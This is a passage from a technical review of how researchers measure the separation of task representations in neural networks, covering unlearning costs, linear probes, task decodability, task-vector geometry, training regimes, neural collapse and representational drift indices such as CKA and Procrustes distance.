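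An algorithm can always make a model forget more by doing more damage, so a fair comparison has to fix the amount of forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings of each algorithm, ran each setting five times, and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. A rise of 0.4 means the model assigns about a third less probability to the correct next token. They measured the damage as the rise in loss on the other text at that point.

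| Algorithm | Cost to retained text in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | Cost to adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as high | about 4 times as high |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as high, with overlapping standard errors | same order of models, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | about 4 times as high, but the 20% model did as well as the less entangled group | no clear order |

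The WGA result is the most convincing. The six models split into the same two groups by cost as by separation, which is a more specific match than both quantities rising together. RMU's factor of 4 is less convincing, because its costs were about a hundred times smaller than WDR's and one of the six models was out of place.

This is the best evidence so far that these measures track a property that has consequences. But Wybitul and colleagues caution that their changes to the training procedure may have affected other properties of the models as well as entanglement.

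One such property that almost certainly changed is localization, since Selective Gradient Masking is designed to put a subject's knowledge in a known, small part of the network. Wybitul and colleagues distinguish localization from entanglement at the start of their paper, but their treatment should increase both localization and disentanglement. If most of what the model knows about biology is in a few neurons, an algorithm could easily remove it by changing only those neurons, however close together the point clouds were. Separating the two explanations would require models in which the point clouds moved apart without the knowledge becoming more localized, or the other way round.

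The models also began with different losses, so a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting in each. The repeated runs show how much the unlearning varies, but only one model was trained at each level. Because the comparison is between two groups of three models, chance differences in the training of one or two of them could affect it considerably.

Even if entanglement is the cause, the experiment can't show which measure of it is best. One setting controlled the whole series, and all three measures changed with it. Choosing between them would require models that they rank differently. The measures were also taken at the last of 16 layers, whereas RMU changed weights only in layers 5 to 7.

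### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

The unlearning results concern what happens when someone edits a model. Neither they nor a probe's success shows whether the separated information affects the unedited model's answers.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, examined this gap using technical drawings. They gave eight language models text descriptions of sketches, listing shapes and their coordinates, with all statements about how the shapes relate removed. They then used a linear probe to identify the relation between two shapes from the shapes' activation vectors, with eight possible answers such as parallel, tangent, concentric or no relation. The point clouds here belong to relations rather than tasks, but the same problem arises for any separation a probe detects.

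They scored the probes by macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the eight classes, counting each class equally. Guessing would score 0.125, and the probes scored between 0.678 and 0.720. When they split the data for training and testing, they kept pairs of shapes from the same sketch together.

A score this far above chance, though usually taken as evidence of learning, does not by itself show that the models had learned geometry. Liang and colleagues also trained probes on copies of the same architectures with random weights, and those scored 0.475 to 0.546. A linear classifier working directly on the coordinates scored only 0.372. Random layers still carry the input forward and mix it in nonlinear ways, which gives a probe more combinations of the original numbers to work with. Compared with the random-weight copies, training the language models added about 0.17 to 0.22, well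 under half of the gap between the trained models' probe scores and chance.

Training added little for a second property, which was whether a whole sketch has too few constraints, too many or the right number. Probes on the trained models scored 0.718 to 0.739, but probes on the random models already scored 0.676 to 0.690. The trained models scored higher on this property than on the relations between shapes, even though training had improved the score less.

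The same baseline matters when measuring how separate two tasks are. A network with random weights would separate sums from sentences to be translated very well, because they contain different tokens. Comparing the trained model with a random copy shows how much of the separation comes from training. Liang and colleagues used only one random copy of each architecture, and several would give a better idea of how much the baseline varies.

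They next gave each model the same kind of description and had it complete a statement of how two shapes were related, choosing among the same eight answers. The models' answers scored from 0.028 to 0.344, while probes tested on the same pairs scored at least 0.683. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from the models' bias towards certain words. Correcting for how likely each answer was without any real input raised the scores to between 0.142 and 0.380. Giving one model four solved examples raised its score only from 0.089 to 0.138. The comparison also favoured the probes, because they learned from thousands of labelled pairs, while the models had to infer the question's meaning from the prompt. The results show that the models didn't express the information in this format, but they may still have used it.

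Liang and colleagues then intervened on three of the models. They added noise to the description of one shape, kept the cases in which this changed the probe's prediction, and restored the original activations for that shape at one layer. Restoring them at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows that the restored activations affect what the probe reads later on. But they measured the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer, so the result isn't evidence that the model uses the information.

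The steering test measured the model's answers under a steering vector from "no relation" to "parallel", applied at several strengths. Even at the greatest strength, the answer changed to "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, and random directions of the same length did about as well. For the property of the whole sketch, steering never produced the intended answer. A probe can therefore separate two classes even when the direction between their centroids gives no control over the model's answers. The test covered only one change of answer for each property, and a different direction for each example might have worked better.

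Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs made much more difference. The three models then scored 0.637 to 0.699 on the question they had failed, close to the original probes' scores. Classifiers trained on the same 400 pairs but given only the coordinates scored at most 0.484, so the models' existing representations probably helped. But fine-tuning can change the representations as well as how the model turns them into words. Liang and colleagues did not compare the representations before and after, so the result doesn't show that the models already represented the answer and only learned to state it.

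## What training does to the separation of tasks

Unlike Liang and colleagues, Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured a model's representations as well as its answers before and after fine-tuning. They argue that a model gets better at several tasks by learning to separate its representations of them. In small networks, the representations do tend to separate as performance improves, unless the tasks can share a method. In a large model, however, the study's results include a case where accuracy rose a lot with no increase in separation, and another where separation rose a lot but accuracy improved little.

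All the tasks use *in-context learning*, in which the model has to infer the task from a few solved examples in the prompt, such as fruits paired with their colours. The standard prompts never name the task, so the inputs for different tasks can look almost the same. This removes many of the confounds that would affect a comparison of, say, addition with translation.

### Four tasks that separate in steps

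The first experiment used a small transformer and four artificial tasks. Each example pairs a list of 16 random numbers with an answer, which is their weighted sum plus a little noise. Only four of the weights are nonzero. The task determines which four, and no two tasks use the same inputs. The values of the weights change with every prompt, so the model has to infer them from up to 20 examples. If it recognizes the task, it has only four unknowns and needs about four examples, rather than the 16 it may need otherwise. A fast drop in error within a prompt therefore indicates that the model has recognized the task.

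Early in training, the model's errors resembled those of a method that ignores the task. Around epoch 10, the loss on one task dropped abruptly. In plots of the layer-5 activations, that task's cloud moved away from the other three, and the model began using the faster four-weight method for it. The loss on the other three tasks fell in two smaller steps, around epochs 10 and 40. By the end, all four clouds were separate and the model used the four-weight method for every task.

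Han and colleagues then replaced the layer-5 activations for prompts from one task with the average activations of another. At epoch 20, swaps among the three tasks that had not yet separated made little difference, while swaps between those tasks and the one that had separated raised the loss sharply. At the end of training, every swap between tasks raised the loss, and inserting a task's own average lowered it. So the model's method depended on where its activations lay, which the timing alone could not show. The experiment doesn't show whether separation came first and made the better method possible, or the other way round.

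The sequence of steps is less general than the main account suggests. In two of three repeat runs with different random seeds, one task again had its own loss curve, but in the third the loss fell at the same time for all four tasks. With six tasks, one separated after about 100 epochs, a second after about 200, and the remaining four after about 300.

Related tasks may never separate. In another variant, eight tasks formed two groups, and the tasks within each group used the same eight inputs. The two groups separated around epoch 5, when the loss fell steeply, but the tasks within each group stayed entangled through the end of training.

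A further experiment mixed four families of function: linear, sparse linear, leaky ReLU (a straight line with a bend) and quadratic. The transformer learned all but the quadratic family, yet its representations of the families overlapped heavily. When Han and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time, they found that the transformer relied on the same heads for all three families it had learned. They suggest that one linear-regression method solves all three, so telling them apart would not improve the predictions. If so, a model can perform well despite a low separability score. However, the paper's appendix contradicts this account, describing the mixture as linear, cubic and sinusoidal functions and citing the same figure as evidence of clear separation. The experiment with overlapping inputs is therefore more reliable evidence that representations of related tasks can stay poorly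 separated.

### Task decodability

To put a number on separation, Han and colleagues use *task decodability*, a nearest-neighbour classifier score for several tasks at once. The procedure is:

1. Run 100 prompts for each task and record the activation vector at the token just before the answer.
2. For each vector $h$, find its 10 nearest neighbours among all the others, whatever their task.
3. Predict the task that is most common among those 10, and call it $\hat z(h)$.
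4. Report the share of correct predictions,

$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(h,z)\in S} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat z(h) = z\right],$$

where $S$ contains every activation vector $h$ together with its true task $z$. They repeat this at every layer and use the layer with the highest score.

The score depends on which tasks are in the set. Adding a very different task would raise the average, because its points would have few neighbours from other tasks, and adding a near-duplicate of an existing task would lower it. Han and colleagues point this out and say that the score is meaningful only for tasks similar enough to be confused with one another.

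They applied it to two such sets in pretrained models. In the first, the model reads a sentence and gives its first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In the second, it combines two five-digit binary numbers with one of six logical operators: AND, NAND, OR, NOR, XOR or XNOR. Each set also has a Null task, whose answers are random words or random digits. Guessing would give a decodability of about 0.15.

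In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, decodability peaked at layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for the operators. AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed clear clusters when the prompt contained enough examples, while XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with Null. Inserting the average activation of the correct task raised accuracy by up to about 14% for well-separated tasks, and inserting the Null average lowered it by up to about 15%. For the overlapping tasks, the changes were only about 2% and 6%. Tasks with higher decodability also tended to have higher accuracy in this model and four other transformers with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

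The binary tasks have a confound. For random inputs, the share of answer digits that are 1 is a quarter under AND and NOR, half under XOR, XNOR and Null, and three quarters under OR and NAND. If a model's representations reflected only the number of ones in the prompt, XOR and XNOR would therefore be grouped with Null, as they were in Llama. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would not separate AND from NOR. Choosing inputs so that every operator produces the same share of ones would show how much of the separation remains.

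Han and colleagues also measured decodability and accuracy at checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model, from step 1,000 to step 500,000 of its pretraining. The two rose together, but gradually rather than in the steps seen in the small transformer. This is weak evidence that they are connected, since almost everything about a language model improves over pretraining. The evidence would be stronger if the tasks whose decodability rose first were also the first to improve in accuracy.

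### What fine-tuning and prompting changed

Experiments that change the separation give better evidence. Han and colleagues fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B on each set of tasks. Separately, they left the weights unchanged and stated the task in the prompt, with instructions such as "Find the first noun in the sentence." Every prompt contained four solved examples.

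| | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Operators: decodability | Operators: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Tuning the first ten layers raised both decodability and accuracy. It also beat tuning the last ten by 35.5 percentage points on parts of speech and 23.9 on the operators. Han and colleagues take this as support for their view that early layers identify the task and later layers carry it out, so better identification leads to better answers. But early layers feed every later one, so tuning them could have improved much more than task identification.

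Decodability is unchanged after tuning the last ten layers because the score comes from layers 15 and 13, which run before the tuned layers, 23 to 32. The unchanged score is therefore not a finding about learning. But this row shows that accuracy on the operators can rise by 40 points while the separation at the measured layer stays exactly the same.

The tuned model's accuracy also suggests that the score misses information available to the model. Two different operators agree on at most three of the four possible pairs of digits, so they give the same five-digit answer at most $(3/4)^5$, or 24%, of the time. A model that identified the operator on 43% of prompts and applied a wrong one to the rest could therefore get at most about 57% right, but the tuned model got 66.3%. Either the earlier layers contained information about the operator that nearest neighbours did not detect, perhaps in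 directions with little variance, or the last ten layers computed it from the examples.

For parts of speech, naming the task in the prompt raised decodability from 0.68 to 0.97, almost its maximum, but raised accuracy by only 8.9 points. Tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy by about as much without changing decodability, and tuning the first ten produced twice the accuracy that naming the task did.

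The decodability score after prompting is hard to interpret because each task now has its own instruction, and the classifier could simply be detecting those words. Han and colleagues warn of this and note that decodability for the operators was already high in the model's first layers, before the model could have inferred much from the examples. Ponde and colleagues instead put the same instruction before every text, and their two classes became slightly less separable. A prompt can therefore move two point clouds apart or together, depending on whether it differs between them.

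Han and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which a model can fail either by not recognizing the task or by not knowing how to do it. The table fits that description well, but it doesn't support their stronger suggestion that better separation may be why examples, prompts and fine-tuning all help.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) studies how small transformers represent tasks that were in their training data and tasks that were not. It uses problems simple enough that the ideal prediction can be calculated.

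The simplest problem involves loaded dice. Each prompt is a series of rolls of one die, and the model has to predict the next roll. If every prompt in training comes from one of three dice, the best strategy is to work out how likely each die is given the rolls so far, then average the three dice's probabilities for the next roll, weighted by how likely each die is. Suppose the dice show a six with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. After a single six, the weights are 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14, so the probability of another six is 0.39. Yan and colleagues call this strategy *Bayesian task retrieval*.

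Retrieval fails on a fourth die that always lands on six, because no average of the three familiar dice can give a six a probability above 0.5. Counting how often each face has come up works much better, and it works for any die. This second strategy is called *extrapolative task learning* in the paper.

The two strategies leave different traces in the activations. For familiar tasks in a middle layer, the activation vector at position $t$ is approximately

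$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t} ,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average over all tasks and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token $s_t$. The *task vector* $\theta_k$ is the difference between task $k$'s centroid and the overall average after a long context. The coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to 1, and they closely matched the ideal probabilities for dice, for linear regression and for Markov chains (sequences in which each token depends only on the one before).

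With three tasks, the task vectors form a triangle. The activation vector starts near the middle and moves towards one corner as evidence accumulates. The separation between two tasks therefore depends on how far into the prompt one measures it, so comparisons between checkpoints need prompts with the same number of examples.

An activation's position inside the triangle also affects the output. When Yan and colleagues moved activations to random points in the triangle, the model's predictions shifted towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. The KL divergence between the predictions and the mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains.

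To see how the second strategy develops, Yan and colleagues trained models on three major tasks, which supplied 90% of the prompts, and a varying number of minor tasks, which shared the other 10%. Models with few minor tasks kept using retrieval, while those with many switched to extrapolation during training and did better on tasks they had never seen. The switch happened because adding minor tasks left less data for each one. When the researchers held the amount of data per minor task fixed, the switch did not occur in the range they could test. Making the model wider or training it for longer only delayed the switch.

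They then measured how much of the average activation for unfamiliar tasks lay in the plane of the three major task vectors. This share started high in every model, which means the network initially represented unfamiliar tasks along the same directions as familiar ones. It fell towards zero only in models with many minor tasks. They also compared this plane with the directions that matter for predictions on unfamiliar tasks. Those directions began inside the plane and ended up overlapping with it no more than random directions would.

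The overlap with a plane in these models' 128 dimensions would be only 0.016 by chance, so the final value means little by itself. The fall is informative because it shows that training removed an overlap that the network once had.

Yan and colleagues removed each set of directions in turn to test whether the two sets have different functions. They express the damage as a percentage of the improvement the model normally gains from context, so 100% means the context no longer helps.

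| Problem | Familiar plane removed: damage to familiar tasks | Familiar plane removed: damage to unfamiliar tasks | Other directions removed: damage to familiar tasks | Other directions removed: damage to unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This is a clear double dissociation, and removing random directions did at most 3% damage. But the search for the "other directions" considered only directions perpendicular to the familiar plane, so this experiment does not show that they are perpendicular. The intervention also subtracted more than the whole component along them, which reverses the component's sign and may do more damage than deleting it would.

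The evidence from pretrained models is less direct, and Yan and colleagues made no interventions on them. In 12 of these models, activations for familiar word tasks such as translation and antonyms approached the correct corner as the prompt gained examples, though Gemma-3-4B was a partial exception. Activations for strange variants of those tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to the plane of the familiar tasks, but almost any direction would in so many dimensions. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read statements by one of three personas, and the coefficient for the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128.

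Some tasks have no usable centroid of this kind. When the same researchers hid a string of balanced brackets among random tokens, the model kept track of the whole string so far. Wherever it had to match a distant bracket, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance in its activations. A task's average activation captures little about such a model, because the important differences are between prompts within the task.

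### What determines whether tasks share directions

In these experiments, the overlap between task representations depended on how similar the tasks were and how many tasks the training data contained. The network's starting weights and activation function also matter.

When a network starts with large weights, its hidden representations stay close to their random starting point during training, with many dimensions and little structure. This is called the *lazy* regime. In the *rich* regime, the network starts with small weights, and training builds structured representations in fewer dimensions. Flesch and colleagues studied both regimes in *Rich and lazy learning of task representations in brains and neural networks* (2021), and Flesch's later work connected them to different trade-offs among speed, robustness and interference between tasks.

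Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, studied how the two regimes affect forgetting. Their networks learned task A, then task B, and then returned to task A. In each task, the network learned the positions of six plants on a circular dial in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter position was its summer position plus a fixed angle, and this angle was the task's rule. Task B had new plants and a rule that was the same as task A's, slightly different or very different. The researchers trained about 3,050 networks, multiplying the starting weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2.

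They measured forgetting by fitting a mixture of two distributions, one centred on task A's rule and the other on task B's, to the network's winter answers on the second encounter with task A. The weight on task B's rule is the interference, so 0 means the network still applied task A's rule and 1 means it had switched completely to task B's.

In an ordinary recurrent network with 50 units, interference was low when the starting weights were large and grew as they got smaller. Accuracy on task A fell most when the two rules were very different. Structured, low-dimensional representations therefore went with more forgetting when the next task conflicted with the last. Korte and colleagues caution that the size of the starting weights also affects how the optimization proceeds, so the number of dimensions may not have caused the forgetting.

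For comparison, a modular network sent task A's inputs to one group of 25 units and task B's to another. Interference stayed low at every weight scale, which the design almost guarantees. While the network trains on task B, the units for task A receive no input and output exactly zero, so gradient descent leaves all their weights unchanged. Training on one task can affect the other only through the constant terms in the shared output layer.

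The same feature casts doubt on the paper's main geometric result. Korte and colleagues report that, with small starting weights, the modular network's subspaces for the two tasks were closely aligned when the rules matched, further apart when they were similar, and nearly perpendicular when they were very different. But if each task activates only its own units, the two subspaces must be exactly perpendicular in every case. The reported angles may come from a different grouping of the inputs, since the main text describes splitting them by "feature" and the appendix by task. The main text and appendix also differ on whether the figures show the largest or smallest principal angle. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have a smallest angle of 0 degrees and a largest of 90, so the choice could reverse the conclusion. It is reasonable to expect networks to share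 directions between similar tasks and separate dissimilar ones, but these angles don't establish that they do.

A network's activation function affects how much it preserves differences between inputs that its output doesn't need. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes, with two clusters in each. Some networks used the Tanh function, which levels off for large positive and negative inputs, and others used ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and keeps rising for positive ones. Both kinds learned to separate the classes. During training, other groupings of the clusters became harder to tell apart in the Tanh networks and easier in the ReLU networks.

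The update rule for a hidden neuron explains the difference. If the neuron has input weights $w$ and activation function $f$, each training step changes the weights by an amount proportional to

$$\Delta w = \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, f'(w\cdot x_i)\, x_i ,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error on input $x_i$, scaled by the neuron's output weight. For ReLU, the slope $f'$ is 1 if the input activates the neuron and 0 if it doesn't. The neuron therefore learns only from inputs that already activate it, and it tends to specialize in one cluster. For Tanh, the slope is small wherever the neuron already responds strongly, so it learns most from the clusters it has so far neglected and ends up treating both clusters in a class alike. When Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU so that it levelled off at 1, the networks behaved almost exactly like Tanh networks. The same contrast between the two functions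 appeared in image classifiers, though its size varied.

These networks learned one task at a time, so the result applies to separate tasks only by analogy. If two of the clusters were inputs from different tasks that required the same answer, a Tanh network would tend to merge them and a ReLU network would tend to keep them apart. But when no straight boundary could separate the classes in the input, neither kind of network organized its single hidden layer by class. With a lot of noise in training, Tanh networks preserved the arrangement of the inputs much as ReLU networks did.

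### Separation of output classes

Researchers have known for longer that training separates the classes within a single task. Near the end of a classifier's training, the activations in its last layer often show *neural collapse*, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the activations for each class converge on their average, and the class averages spread as far apart as possible, at equal angles to one another. With $K$ classes, the cosine similarity between any two averages, measured from their common centre, is $-1/(K-1)$, or about −0.11 for ten classes. The variance within each class approaches zero, so ratios of distance to spread such as $q$ grow without limit.

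Collapse could make two tasks less separable. Suppose a network answers two different yes-or-no questions through the same two outputs. If its last layer collapsed completely, all inputs with the answer "yes" would land on one point and all inputs with the answer "no" on another, whichever question they belonged to. If both questions had the same share of "yes" answers, the tasks' point clouds would coincide and task decodability would fall to chance, even if the network answered every question correctly. So a drop in separation at the last layer need not mean that training has harmed performance on either task, and middle layers are a better place to measure.

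How close a network comes to this extreme depends on its design. Alleman and colleagues point out that training changes a network's weights, so the architecture, the activation function and the inputs all limit where the last layer's activations can go. The usual theory of neural collapse leaves out these limits because it treats the activations as if training could set them freely.

"Separation" also has an unrelated meaning in research on fine-tuning. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Li and colleagues computed how sensitive each training example's loss was to changes in selected weights, and measured how much these sensitivities differed between examples. In 90 fine-tuning runs, the average gap grew from 12.4 percentage points near epoch 2 to 16.7 at epoch 10,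 and the differences between examples rose and fell with the gap in every run. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning first relies on features that many examples share, and later on features of individual examples that don't help with new data.

They measured gradients rather than activations, so their results are not evidence about point clouds. But if late fine-tuning does fit individual examples, classes or tasks could look more separate on training inputs than on new ones. Separation during fine-tuning should therefore be measured on inputs the model has not trained on.

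## Following separation through a training run

Measurements taken only before and after training can miss a separation that rises and then collapses in between. They also can't show whether the two tasks separated before or after the model improved. Detecting either requires measuring the separation at many checkpoints.

Researchers have better-established tools for measuring representational drift, the change in a model's activations for the same inputs. Drift is worth recording during a training run because it can explain why a measure of separation has changed, but it does not replace measuring separation.

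### Three drift indices

Suppose a researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through two checkpoints and records one layer's activations. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the $n \times d$ matrices of activations, where row $i$ of each corresponds to input $i$. The researcher first subtracts each column's average from that column.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a direction in each checkpoint's activation space such that the inputs' projections onto the two directions correlate as highly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of directions, whose projections must be uncorrelated with those already found. If the correlations are $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_d$, a common summary is

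$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{d}\left\|Q_Y^{\top}Q_X\right\|_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of $X$ and $Y$. This is the formula for subspace overlap, applied in a space with one dimension per input instead of one per neuron.

*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) asks whether the same inputs resemble each other in both checkpoints. The table $XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first checkpoint, $YY^{\top}$ holds the same for the second, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

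$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F} .$$

*Procrustes distance* finds the rotation or reflection that brings one checkpoint's points as close as possible to the other's, and measures the gap that remains:

$$d^2_{\mathrm{Proc}} = \min_{R^{\top}R = I}\|Y - XR\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_* .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually divide $X$ and $Y$ by their Frobenius norms first, so the squared distance ranges from 0 to 2.

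| Index | Value for identical activations | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by a change of unit | Unchanged by any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear CKA | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | yes | only after dividing by the norms | no |

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, who proposed CKA for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), argue that an index should ignore rotations but not arbitrary stretching. Stretching changes how gradient descent proceeds, and networks trained from different starting weights tend to have similar high-variance directions. CCA ignores all invertible linear maps, so it generally gives the same value for every pair of checkpoints if a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, that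 value is 1, provided the activation vectors are linearly independent. Even with 10,000 inputs, two unrelated random representations would score about 0.41.

CKA has a milder form of this problem. For two unrelated sets of standard Gaussian activations, its expected value is about $d/(n+d)$, or 0.80 for 1,000 inputs in 4,096 dimensions. If the activations effectively occupied only 50 dimensions, it would be 0.05. A CKA of 0.8 between two checkpoints could therefore be strong evidence that their representations are similar or no evidence, depending on how the variance is spread across dimensions.

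The indices can give very different results for the same change. Suppose a layer has one rogue dimension with a standard deviation of 100 and 999 ordinary dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example, and training replaces the contents of only the ordinary dimensions with unrelated values of the same size. With unlimited inputs, $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ would be 0.001, close to its value for unrelated representations, while CKA would be 0.99999, close to its value for identical ones. The squared Procrustes distance would be 0.18 out of a possible 2. In the earlier version of this example, the ordinary dimensions carried almost all of the separation between two tasks, so that separation could vanish without a noticeable change in CKA.

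All three indices are also unaffected by a shift that adds the same vector to every activation, because subtracting the column averages removes it. Narrow fine-tuning tends to produce this kind of shift, so it helps to record the change in the average activation separately during a fine-tuning run.

### Tests of the drift indices

By 2021 researchers were using several indices that gave conflicting answers to basic questions, such as which layers of two networks were most alike. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed judging an index by whether it is sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to changes that don't.

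The first test used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. Such models make similar predictions, so their matching layers should be close. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is a variant of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the activations. It gave a larger distance between layer 7 of one model and layer 7 of the other than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA did much better, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

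The order was reversed on sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until each index exceeded its typical value for two models with different seeds. CKA exceeded its value only after 97% of the components were gone, when the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance did so at about 85%, when probe accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when it was 75%.

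For a more systematic test, they assembled collections of networks or layers and took the most accurate member of each as a reference. They then checked whether the members that an index placed furthest from the reference also differed most from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
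| Pretraining seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | accuracy where shared words are misleading | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

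Ding and colleagues find Procrustes distance more consistent than CKA and PWCCA and often close to the best, and they suggest building a new index on it. But its average score across all the language tests was only slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

The fine-tuning rows are the most relevant to monitoring. Across 100 copies of one pretrained model that differed only in fine-tuning seed, all three indices partly tracked accuracy on unusual inputs, even though they were computed from activations on ordinary inputs. When the pretraining seed also varied, the indices hardly tracked accuracy, and Ding and colleagues presented those cases as a challenge for future work. Monitoring a single run may be easier, because successive checkpoints share a history and usually resemble each other far more than separately trained networks do.

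*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 indices, 14 architectures and six tests. One tests whether an index can distinguish models trained on true labels from models trained on random ones, and another tests whether it can distinguish models that rely on different shortcuts in the data. No index performed best in every setting. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

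CKA did best on language models, but it tracked some differences between them much better than others. For BERT models trained on film reviews, its rank correlation was 0.48 with differences in the models' individual predictions and −0.06 with differences in their accuracy. Preprocessing also mattered a lot. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale the activations scored 0.49 and 0.86 at recognizing BERT models trained on random labels. The benchmark uses only the last hidden layer, so its rankings may not hold for the middle layers, where one would usually look for task representations.

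Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers before comparing two networks. They turn each layer's table of similarities into a random walk among the inputs, then multiply the walks together so that similarities found in every layer count for more. They report the best results so far on parts of the ReSi benchmark. But a high similarity score is still weak evidence that two networks work the same way. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, compared image models with very different architectures. CKA scored the correct architecture highest, but some of the wrong ones scored nearly as high.

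Measuring only some of a layer's neurons also biases the indices. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that CKA and CCA then underestimate similarity, because the principal components of a small sample of neurons point in different directions from those of the whole population. The error is largest for components with less variance. In one simulation, the model more similar to a "brain" shared the brain's smaller components, and it scored lower than a less similar model when only 30 neurons were available. Their correction estimates how variance falls off across the full set of components and uses this to infer the similarity of the full populations. In artificial data where the true similarity was 1, it gave a value close to 1 from about 20 neurons.

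Neuroscientists can't avoid this bias, but anyone with access to a model's activations can avoid it by reading every dimension. It still matters for monitoring if someone saves only a random subset of dimensions to reduce storage. The bias depends on how the variance is spread, so it could change during training and be mistaken for drift.

### Frozen and retrained probes

A probe trained on the first checkpoint depends on the coordinates of that checkpoint, but CKA and most measures of separation do not. For the example clouds $A$ and $B_2$, the best probe at the first checkpoint assigns a point to $B_2$ if its vertical coordinate is above 1, and it is right 84.1% of the time.

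Now suppose training rotates every activation by 90 degrees about the origin. The two clouds are as separate as before, and CKA between the checkpoints is exactly 1. But the vertical coordinate now holds the old horizontal coordinate, which has the same distribution for both tasks. The old probe therefore performs at chance, while a new one would again reach 84.1%.

| Change to the activations | CKA with the first checkpoint | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUC | Retrained probe, accuracy |
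|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 84.1% | 0.92 | 84.1% |
| Everything rotates by 90 degrees | 1 | 50.0% | 0.50 | 84.1% |
| Everything moves up by 2 | 1 | 57.9% | 0.92 | 84.1% |
| $B_2$ slides onto $A$ | 0.92 | 50.0% | 0.50 | 50.0% |

Running a frozen probe alongside one retrained at every checkpoint therefore helps to distinguish drift in the representation from a loss of separation. If only the frozen probe fails, the representation has drifted but the tasks are still separable, whereas if both fail, the tasks have become less separable. The frozen probe's AUC also helps to identify the type of drift, since a uniform shift leaves it unchanged but a rotation lowers it. CKA is a poor guide here because it stays at 0.92 when the two tasks become completely indistinguishable.

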